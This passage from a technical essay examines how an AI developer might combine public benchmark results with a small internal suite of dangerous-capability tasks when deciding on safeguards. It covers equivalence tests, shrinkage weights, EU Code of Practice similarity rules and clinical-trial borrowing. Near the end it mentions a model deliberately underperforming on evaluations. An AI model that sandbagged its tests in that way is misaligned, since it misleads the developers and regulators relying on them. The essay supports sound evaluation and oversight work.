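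A wider margin barely helps. *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) uses margins of 0.25 or 0.30 standard deviations of a single result, which would be 11.5 or 13.7 points here. Even with the 13.7-point margin, the estimates would have to agree to within 1.4 points.

The developer could accept a higher error rate instead. *Comparison of Bayesian methods* tried rates of 10% and 50%. At 10%, the observed difference would have to be below 2.4 points to pass. At 50%, it would only have to be below the margin, so the observed 10 points would pass. However, a true gap of 12 points would also pass about half the time.

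The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses a nominal level of 20% to test whether a pesticide poses a low risk to bee colonies. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) compares this test with a proposed alternative at the same level. With ten sites per treatment, the alternative wrongly classified 48% of pesticides with a 12% harmful effect as low risk, while EFSA's test misclassified fewer than 20%. The alternative needed a nominal level of about 2% to give the same protection. A developer should therefore simulate how often a harmful gap would pass its test rather than rely on the nominal level. At EFSA's 20% level, the difference in the running example would have to be below 5.7 points to pass, so it would fail.

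With 40 tasks, an equivalence test will usually be inconclusive. To learn more about the gap, the developer needs results from other models.

### Running public models on the internal suite

The most useful check is probably to run several public models on the internal tasks, with the same elicitation as the new model. For each public model, the developer subtracts the success rate predicted by the outside fit from the measured rate. The result directly measures the part of the gap that comes from differences in tasks, tools and scoring.

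Suppose six public models score an average of 10 points higher than the outside fit predicts, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points. If each measurement is as noisy as the new model's, the average gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a test would detect a true average gap of 12 points nearly 80% of the time. The developer can then add 10 points to its outside estimate. This correction raises the value of the outside estimate from about 18 internal tasks to about 65, even after allowing for error in the correction and for the new model's own departure from the average.

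The figure of 65 is optimistic because all the models attempt the same 40 tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy or hard, the resulting error affects both the correction and the internal estimate.

The check requires 240 runs and adapting the tools to each model, but no new tasks. Open-weight models are the easiest to use because the developer can fine-tune them and remove their safeguards. The developer usually can't do either with a competitor's closed model, so refusals may make the measured gap too small. The developer also can't simply copy results from other companies' reports. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that biological evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

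A large average gap can be acceptable because the developer can correct for it. Gaps that vary much more than noise would explain are a bigger problem, because the average is then a poor guide to the next model's gap. Another warning sign is a gap that grows with capability. If it is 4 points for the weakest public model and 16 for the strongest, a correction of 10 is too small for a new model that is stronger still. Even with consistent gaps across six public models, the developer can't tell whether the new model has made a jump in capability that those models did not.

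### Back-testing on earlier internal models

Earlier models that the developer later tested more fully give some evidence about that. Suppose one of these models has now attempted 400 tasks. The developer refits the outside estimate using only results published before that model's release. It draws 40 of the 400 tasks at random, in whole families if the tasks come in families, and applies the rule it plans to use. It then compares the combined estimate with the rate on all 400 tasks. Repeating the draw a thousand times shows whether borrowing would have reduced the average squared error for that model.

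This needs good records but few or no new runs. The full results also measure the old model's gap with a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 7.5 for a model with 40 results.

It's a bad sign if borrowing increased the error, or if the combined estimates were nearly always too low. With six earlier models and no bias, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that all six estimates were too low. But six models provide only six gaps, however many times the developer redraws the tasks. If those gaps have a root-mean-square size of 8 points, a 95% interval for the typical gap runs from about 5 to 18 points, assuming the gaps are independent and normally distributed around zero. That interval includes the 12 points at which borrowing starts to do harm. Successive models from one company also share methods and data, so they probably provide less information than six independent models would.

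A back-test that uses only earlier models from a period of steady progress can't show how accurate the method is when capabilities jump. The developer should therefore also include the release that most surprised its staff.

### Plotting the estimate against the penalty strength

Plotting the combined estimate against λ takes little effort. The table gives some points on that curve for the running example. For each λ, it also gives the gap above which that λ makes the estimate worse, and the chance that the usual 5% test on 40 tasks would detect a gap of that size.

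| Penalty strength λ | Combined estimate | Harmful above a gap of | Chance of detecting that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.0% | 21.6 points | 82% |
| 20 | 26.7% | 16.1 points | 57% |
| 40 | 25.0% | 12.4 points | 38% |
| 80 | 23.3% | 10.0 points | 27% |
| 160 | 22.0% | 8.6 points | 21% |

A stronger pull toward the public result becomes harmful at a smaller gap, which the developer is less likely to notice. Plotting the estimate against λ shows only how much the estimate depends on λ. The shape of the curve is no evidence of similarity, because for a single success rate it always runs smoothly from the internal estimate to the outside one. The result is bad if people who would defend different values of λ would reach different conclusions.

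Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly recommends trying alternative priors and degrees of borrowing, Becaris Publishing reports. According to *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for such analyses, the FDA also wants companies to quantify the prior's influence, for example as an effective sample size. In the running example, the prior's effective sample size is λ, the number of imaginary tasks.

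The developer can also plot the confidence interval against the largest gap it is willing to assume. *Externally Controlled Trials* describes several versions of this approach. With the weight fixed at 0.475, the combined estimate is 24.8%, and its 95% interval is about 18% to 32% if there is no gap. Allowing for a gap of up to 12 points in either direction widens the interval to 11–38%. Once the allowance exceeds about 14 points, the interval is wider than the one from the internal data alone.

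### Comparing coefficients one at a time

A developer with several coefficients or domains should plot the internal values against the outside ones before relying on any overall measure of distance. Points near a line of slope 1 suggest a match. If they follow a line of slope 0.5 through the origin, the two sources probably differ in scale. If only the intercept is out of place, better elicitation may have raised success on every task.

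An overall test can miss a serious mismatch in one domain. If the outside estimate is 20 points too low in the dangerous domain and correct in the other four, as in the earlier example, a test of all five differences together detects the problem only about half the time, because the other four add only noise. A test of the dangerous domain alone detects it about 76% of the time.

The developer has to choose that domain in advance. If it runs separate 5% tests on ten coefficients that all match, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter cut-off for each test reduces that chance, but it also reduces the power that made separate testing attractive.

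### Measures of prior-data conflict

A **prior-data conflict** occurs when the data support values that the prior treats as very unlikely. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) describes Evans and Moshonov's check for this. The analyst calculates the probability of each possible result under the prior, then adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the one observed. A small total indicates conflict.

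With λ = 40, the prior is equivalent to 40 imaginary tasks with eight successes. If the prior is a beta distribution, the usual choice for a success rate, the total for the observed 12 successes is 25%, so there is no conflict. The total falls below 5% only with 16 or more successes, or with one or none.

But this check is even weaker than the gap test. If the true rate were 32%, a gap of 12 points, the model would solve 16 or more tasks only 18% of the time. The prior allows for a gap of several points, so the data have to be more extreme to contradict it. With a prior that assumed no gap, the check would be almost the same as the gap test.

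The check is still useful for setting limits before running any tasks. For example, the developer can write down that it will borrow from the public results at full strength only if the model solves between 2 and 15 tasks. *WOW* (2025) applied such a rule to real clinical data. The rule excluded the outside placebo results because the observed count fell outside the permitted range, while two other adaptive methods still moved the estimate toward those results.

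If the data conflict with the prior, the developer should first check the data for errors. It can then weaken the prior, as *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests. With 16 successes, reducing λ from 40 to 20 removes the conflict and raises the combined estimate from 30% to 33%. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a sequence of weaker priors before seeing the data, which stops the analyst from choosing a prior for the answer it gives.

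### How the EU's Code of Practice defines similarity

Regulators have had to define similarity between AI models for a different purpose. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is the official page for a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code was published on July 10, 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, which lets a company skip some obligations, including independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published.

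The table compares the main conditions with what borrowing requires.

| Condition in the Code | Does it imply a small gap? |
|---|---|
| The company foresees no materially different risk scenario | No. It concerns how harm could happen |
| Scores on light-weight benchmarks, both general and risk-specific, are all no higher than the reference model's | Partly. It limits the difference in one direction, on those benchmarks |
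| The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards likely to raise the risk materially | Partly. It rules out some known causes of a gap |
| The company has sufficient visibility into the reference model | No, but it makes the causes of a gap easier to find |

Borrowing from the reference model's result requires a model that is neither much weaker nor much stronger than that one. The benchmark condition comes closest to checking this, but a much weaker model would also satisfy it. Shrinking the weaker model's estimate toward the reference model's result would make the estimate too high, which is a large error in the cautious direction.

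The condition also applies to each benchmark separately, so a new model can't meet it through a low average if it scores higher than the reference model in one domain. But if the two models were equally capable and the noise on ten benchmarks were independent, the new one would score no higher on all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons, so some allowance for noise is necessary. The Code permits differences "within a negligible margin of error" and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, without giving a number for either.

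A company that read this as "no significant increase" would find it easier to pass with less data. But the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, which fits an equivalence test better. Suppose a company wants to show at the 5% level that its new model is at most 5 points better than the reference model, and both have success rates near 30%. With 40 independent tasks for each, the new model would have to score about 12 points lower than the reference model to pass. With 1,000 questions each, it could score 1.6 points higher and still pass. The condition is therefore practical mainly on large, cheap benchmarks, and passing on those is limited evidence about the gap on a small suite of realistic tasks.

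The visibility condition rules out most of the models used in a typical outside estimate. The Code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into its own models and any model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will rarely meet that standard. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or meet the obligations it skipped.

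Other parts of the chapter support two of the checks above. Companies must match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, so a developer shouldn't close a gap by testing its own model less thoroughly. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a back-test can measure.

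The similarity conditions appear not to have changed since publication. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an interpretive report from October, deals with who inside a company is responsible for risk. However, the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that compliance still depends partly on companies' own criteria, and that they don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. But signatories must record key decisions and provide the records if the AI Office asks, so a developer that borrows from public results should expect to explain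 its margin.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, uses similarity in the opposite direction. It lists three models that their developers treated as possibly having reached a biological risk threshold. If a new model performs similarly to them on biological benchmarks, the developer presumes that it has reached the threshold too, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, indicates otherwise. If the benchmarks overstate what the new model can do in practice, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards.

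## Using the estimate against a safety threshold

Whether a developer adds safeguards can depend on which tuning rule it uses. Suppose it has committed to adding them if its model's true success rate on the dangerous tasks is 25% or higher. It would have to add them if it estimated the rate from the internal data alone (30%) or with the plug-in rule (26.6%), but not if it used the bias-adjusted rule (24.8%) or test-then-pool (20.7%).

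### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Mean squared error penalizes an estimate 10 points too low as much as one 10 points too high. It is the wrong way to score estimates if a miss means releasing a dangerous model without safeguards and a false alarm means taking some unnecessary precautions.

Suppose the true internal rate is 30% and the public results measure a true rate of 20%. With the internal weight fixed at 0.475, the value from the bias-adjusted rule, shrinkage cuts the mean squared error by 23%. But the combined estimate averages 24.75% and falls below the threshold, missing the danger, 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the internal estimate alone.

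Shrinkage does reduce false alarms. If both true rates are 20%, the internal estimate is wrongly above the threshold about 25% of the time, compared with about 8% for the combined estimate. Whether this justifies shrinkage depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with missing a true rate above the threshold.

If a miss is K times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability that the true rate is above 25% exceeds 1/(1 + K). This cutoff is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, which is roughly equivalent to comparing a point estimate with the threshold, and 5% when K = 19. If we treat each estimate as the centre of a normal distribution and ignore bias, the probability is about 75% for the internal data, 63% for plug-in, 47% for the bias-adjusted rule and 1% for test-then-pool. So at K = 19 the developer should act under the first three rules, but still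 not under test-then-pool, because it treats the gap as zero.

### What shrinkage does to the upper bound

On this reading, acting when the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is at least 5% is the same as acting when a one-sided 95% upper bound is at least 25%. This bound equals the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and it should lie above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

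The upper bound from the internal data is 30 + 1.645 × 7.2, or about 42%. The combined estimate has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its upper bound is 24.8 + 1.645 × 3.6, or about 31%. This is about 11 points lower, but the calculation ignores bias.

Suppose the true rate is 40% and the outside value is 20%. The combined estimate is then 0.525 × 20 = 10.5 points too low on average. Its standard error at that true rate is 3.8 points, so the bias is 2.74 standard errors, but the upper bound adds only 1.645. The bound therefore reaches the true rate only if chance raises the estimate by at least 1.1 standard errors, which happens about 14% of the time rather than the claimed 95%.

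This gap is extreme, but the problem generally runs in the same direction. Kaplan and Liu (2025) point out in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* that a two-sided interval centred on a biased estimate, using that estimate's own standard error, always contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level implies.

Treating ω as fixed also makes the combined estimate look more precise than it is. With the weight fixed at 0.475, one fewer solved task would lower the estimate by 1.2 points, but under the bias-adjusted rule, which recalculates the weight, the same change lowered it by 3.9 points. The real standard error is therefore larger than 3.6 points, and the estimate isn't normally distributed. Chen and colleagues developed their weighting rules for prediction and warned that confidence intervals are hard to construct around biased estimators.

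### Allowing for a maximum gap

As with the earlier two-sided interval, the fix is to state a limit m on how far too low the outside value could be. The combined estimate is then at most (1 − ω)m too low on average, so adding (1 − ω)m to the bound restores its coverage to at least 95%.

| Declared maximum gap | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 31% |
| 10 points | 36% |
| 20 points | 41% |
| Internal data only | 42% |

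A limit of 20 points removes nearly all the gain from borrowing. Above about 21 points, the bound is higher than the one from the internal data alone, so the developer would do better not to borrow. A small limit is hard to defend, because in the earlier back-testing example the results from six previous models were consistent with a typical gap anywhere from 5 to 18 points.

Even the drop from 42% to 36% overstates the usual gain. Most of it comes from the lower centre, because the outside estimate happened to be 10 points below the internal one. If there were really no gap, the bound with a 10-point allowance would sit 11.2 points above the true rate on average, compared with 11.9 for the internal bound.

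Kaplan and Liu offer a simpler repair that centres the interval on the shrunken estimate but keeps the internal standard error. Here the upper limit would be 24.8 + 11.9, or about 37%. They show that a two-sided 95% interval built this way keeps its nominal coverage whenever the shrunken estimate's mean squared error is no higher than the unbiased one's. But a safety threshold needs a one-sided bound, and under the same condition the normal formulas put the worst-case coverage of a nominal 95% bound at about 90%. The condition is the same as the break-even limit, which at this weight means a gap below about 12 points.

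If people can't agree on a limit for the gap, the developer can report how large it would have to be to change the decision. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) name this quantity and develop its theory in *Introducing the b-value*. They compute an interval for every assumed maximum bias, measured in standard errors of the unbiased estimate, and report the bias at which a significant result stops being significant.

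The same idea applies to clearing a model. Suppose the model had solved 7 tasks instead of 12. The internal upper bound would be about 27%, too high to clear it, while the combined bound would be 23.8%, low enough to clear it. But the combined bound rises to the 25% threshold once the declared maximum gap reaches 2.3 points, or about 0.4 internal standard errors. The clearance is fragile because few people who know the tests would vouch that public and internal results agree to within 2.3 points.

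A developer with many parallel domains could try to estimate the size of the gaps from the data. Ordinary empirical Bayes intervals do this, but they usually assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution. Robust empirical Bayes intervals make an assumption only about the gaps' typical size, and are wide enough for the worst distribution of that size. This precaution matters because up to 26% of an arbitrary distribution can lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean, compared with 5% of a normal distribution.

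However, these intervals have 95% coverage only on average across domains, a weakness they share with James–Stein estimates, which reduce total error but not necessarily the error in each domain. With ten domains, the intervals could always cover the true value in nine and cover it only half the time in the tenth, and the average would still be 95%. If the tenth domain is the dangerous one, that average gives little assurance about it.

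### What happens in clinical trials that borrow

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they supplement a small trial in children or in a rare disease by borrowing results from adults or past trials. A false positive (a "type I error") means concluding that a useless drug works, and power is the chance of detecting a drug that does work.

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that if a trial must strictly control false positives, borrowing external information typically can't increase its power. Its example is a trial of 40 children that tests whether the response rate exceeds 20%. Without borrowing, the trial needs at least 13 responders to conclude that it does, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The paper then adds an adult trial in which 12 of 40 patients responded.

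Five borrowing methods, including adaptive ones, lower the cut-off to 11 or 12 responders. But a cut-off of 12 has a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Tightening each method until the rate is back below 5% returns the cut-off to 13, the same as without the adult data.

This is because the outside results are already fixed when the new trial starts, so every borrowing rule amounts to a list of trial outcomes that count as success. For a single success rate, the best list with a given false-positive rate is known to be a simple cut-off, called a uniformly most powerful test. A borrowing rule can only match that cut-off, do worse, or exceed the permitted error rate. The argument would fail if the outside results were fresh random draws from the same distribution as the new ones, but that assumes there is no gap between them.

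To clear a model of a dangerous capability, the developer must reject the hypothesis that the true rate is 25% or higher. A false positive is then a *false clearance*, and power is the chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. Reversing the hypotheses would be a serious mistake, because the developer could then strictly control false alarms while leaving false clearances uncontrolled.

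With 40 independent tasks, the developer can clear the model under an exact calculation if it solves at most 5. The table compares this rule with two borrowing rules that clear the model when their upper bound, calculated without accounting for bias, is below 25%. The outside estimate is 20% throughout.

| Rule | Clears at or below | True rate 15% | True rate 25% | True rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
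| Internal data only | 5 solved | 43% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Fixed weight of 0.475 | 7 solved | 76% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Test-then-pool | 14 solved | over 99% | 95% | 32% |

The last three columns give the chance of clearing a model with that true rate. The fixed weight clears far more of the safe models, but it also clears 18% of those exactly at the threshold. A developer that ignored the public results and raised its cut-off from 5 to 7 would get the same row.

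That is why Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, compare a borrowing method with a no-borrowing test that has the same false-positive rate. The same comparison is a good way to check any developer's claim that public data made its evaluation more powerful.

Test-then-pool is worrying here because it would clear nearly a third of models whose true rate is 40%. It would also clear the model in the running example, which solved 12 tasks, by giving it an upper bound of about 24%.

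### Replies to the no-gain result

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think strict control of false positives is the wrong requirement when relevant outside data exist, and they don't conclude that trials should stop borrowing. The true rate has only one value, and if the outside data are close to it, borrowing makes the right decision more likely. Since no method helps at every possible true rate, they think the choice to borrow depends on whether to trust the outside information.

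Some trial planners openly accept a higher false-positive rate in exchange for power. In *Bayesian methods*, a discussion of sepsis trials, the planners of the Tigris trial say that using data from an earlier trial will raise their false-positive rate above 5% if the treatment does nothing. They could require a 99% probability of benefit instead of 95%, but that would cancel the power gained from the earlier data.

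Others object that the false-positive rate is the wrong number to use. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, contrasts the chance of a positive result when there is no effect with the chance that there is no effect when the result is positive. A decision-maker wants to know the second, which for a developer is the share of cleared models that are dangerous.

That share depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 90% of a developer's models have a true rate of 15%, and the other 10% are dangerous, with a true rate of 40%. Under test-then-pool, only about 3% of cleared models would be dangerous. If half of the models were dangerous, the figure would be 24%, though the rule clears 32% of the dangerous models in both cases. A developer may have a fair idea of the mix for past models, but a jump in capability changes the mix, and that is when the test matters most. Harrell's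 number seems to be the right one to want, but it's hard to get for a new frontier model.

A *robust prior* is meant to limit the damage. It mixes a prior based on the outside data with a nearly flat one, and gives the outside data less weight when the new results conflict with them. In the children's trial, when 12 children responded, an equal mixture raised the probability that the drug works from 94% to 98%. This crossed the 95% line, so the robust prior also increased false positives. Like the other adaptive rules, it protects best when the outside data and the new results differ greatly.

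The developer can also cap how far the outside estimate may move the internal one. A soft-thresholding estimator does this, and Lin and colleagues prefer it to both a fixed weight and test-then-pool because it has a lower worst-case error. With a cap of 3 points, the internal 30% could fall no lower than 27%, even if the public results were 0%. The developer therefore knows the largest possible bias in advance, but gains only a little when the sources agree.

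Another form of limited borrowing runs two tests, one with the outside data and one without. In simulations, *Testing for Treatment Effect Twice Using Internal and External Controls* (2022) found that correcting for the two chances of success kept the false positive rate close to or below the intended level. Accepting whichever test succeeded, without that correction, could raise the rate. A developer would make the same mistake by calculating an internal and a combined bound and clearing the model if either was below 25%.

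Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, accept some type I error inflation but let the amount depend on the observed conflict between the outside and current data. This at least makes the trade-off explicit, though 40 tasks are still too few to measure the conflict well.

The no-gain result is also weaker when several questions are tested at once. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) covers trials that test one drug on several diseases, where no single test is best against every pattern of effects. Borrowing between the disease groups can then increase power for the patterns that matter most. A developer testing five related domains is in a similar position. But the paper warns that most borrowing methods don't control false positives, and suggests that standard multiple-testing procedures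 may be better if strict control is necessary.

### The FDA's position

The US drug regulator, the FDA, has moved some way toward the Bayesian side. Its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) says that trials normally limit false positives to 2.5% in a one-sided test, but that this criterion may not be appropriate when a trial borrows information. A company can instead base success on the probability that the drug works, or choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss from approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one. The second option is the expected-loss calculation from the start of this section.

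There is regulatory precedent for borrowing data from outside a trial. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis borrowed data from a phase 2 trial of the same product. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues cite epilepsy studies where the FDA accepted historical controls even though the false-positive rate could in principle reach 100%.

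A company that borrows from outside sources has to justify its choice of sources and how heavily it will borrow from them before the trial, and the FDA wants to discuss both early. The FDA also wants simulations over a range of assumptions, including pessimistic ones and a case with no effect, and expects companies to show that they didn't pick the most favourable studies.

The FDA warns that if a children's trial uses adult results at full strength, those results may meet the success criterion before any child has enrolled. The running example has the same problem. The developer's outside estimate is 20% with a standard error of 2 points, so its upper bound is 23.3%. Taken at face value, that estimate would clear the model with no internal tests. For any outside estimate, a developer should check whether it would clear the model by itself. If it would, the internal tests can only overturn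 a decision already based on the public results.

The analogy has limits because Rebyota's earlier trial tested the same product, whereas public benchmark results usually describe other models. A drug company also has to persuade a regulator that its prior is reasonable, but a developer that chooses its own outside source, weight and maximum gap, and then clears its own model, doesn't have to persuade an outside reviewer.

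### Options and their costs

The most cautious option that still uses the combined estimate is to reserve it for following progress across many models and deciding which domain to test next. Mean squared error is a sensible target for these tasks because errors in either direction waste similar amounts of effort. When deciding whether to omit safeguards, the developer considers only the internal upper bound.

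This causes many false alarms. With 40 tasks, the developer would fail to clear 57% of models whose true rate is 15%. Reducing that share to 20% would take roughly 100 independent tasks. The tracking estimate will also understate a sudden jump, so the developer should plot the internal estimate beside it.

A second option is to **let outside evidence raise the estimate but never lower it**. The developer calculates both upper bounds and uses the higher one. This can't make false clearances more common than they would be with internal data alone, whatever the gap. The presumption of danger in METR's draft framework is a similar one-way rule.

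In the running example this changes nothing, because the outside estimate is lower. At the same weight, an outside estimate would raise the bound only if it exceeded about 41%. If the developer applied the rule to point estimates instead, any outside estimate above the internal one would raise the final estimate. With no true gap between the two, the final estimate would be about 1.6 points too high on average, because chance differences could raise it but not lower it.

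The rule would rarely apply, because most known causes of a gap between public and internal results make the public results too low, but it is informative when it does. If public results predict a much higher success rate than the developer's own tests found, the developer should suspect weak elicitation, broken tools or a model that is deliberately underperforming, and read the transcripts before trusting either number.

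A developer can also **borrow for clearance with a declared maximum gap**. This is defensible but seldom changes a decision. At a weight of 0.475 and an outside estimate of 20%, it matters only if the model solves 6 of the 40 tasks and the declared maximum is below about 5 points, or solves 7 and the maximum is below 2.3 points. Running public models on the internal suite might justify a limit that tight, but hardly for a model that may be stronger than all of them.

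Whichever option it picks, the developer should publish the internal and outside estimates separately, with the number of tasks and a standard error for each. It should also publish the internal weight ω, the rule that set it, and the date it chose that rule. For the outside source, it should state which models and benchmarks the source covers, how their elicitation differed, and which candidate sources the developer left out.

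The report then gives the assumed gap, the reasons for it, and the upper bound at several alternative gaps. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for their own estimators, because their intervals depend on biases that the analyst may not know. The most useful number to report is probably the gap at which the decision would change. Writing "We cleared the model, and would not have done so if the public results were more than 2.3 points too low" gives an outside expert a specific assumption to dispute, which a combined estimate of 18.8% does not.

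Some of this may be too sensitive to publish, since task results can reveal what a model is able to do. The weight, the assumed gap and the gap that would reverse the decision reveal much less. A developer could publish those three values and give the task results to an outside evaluator or a regulator.
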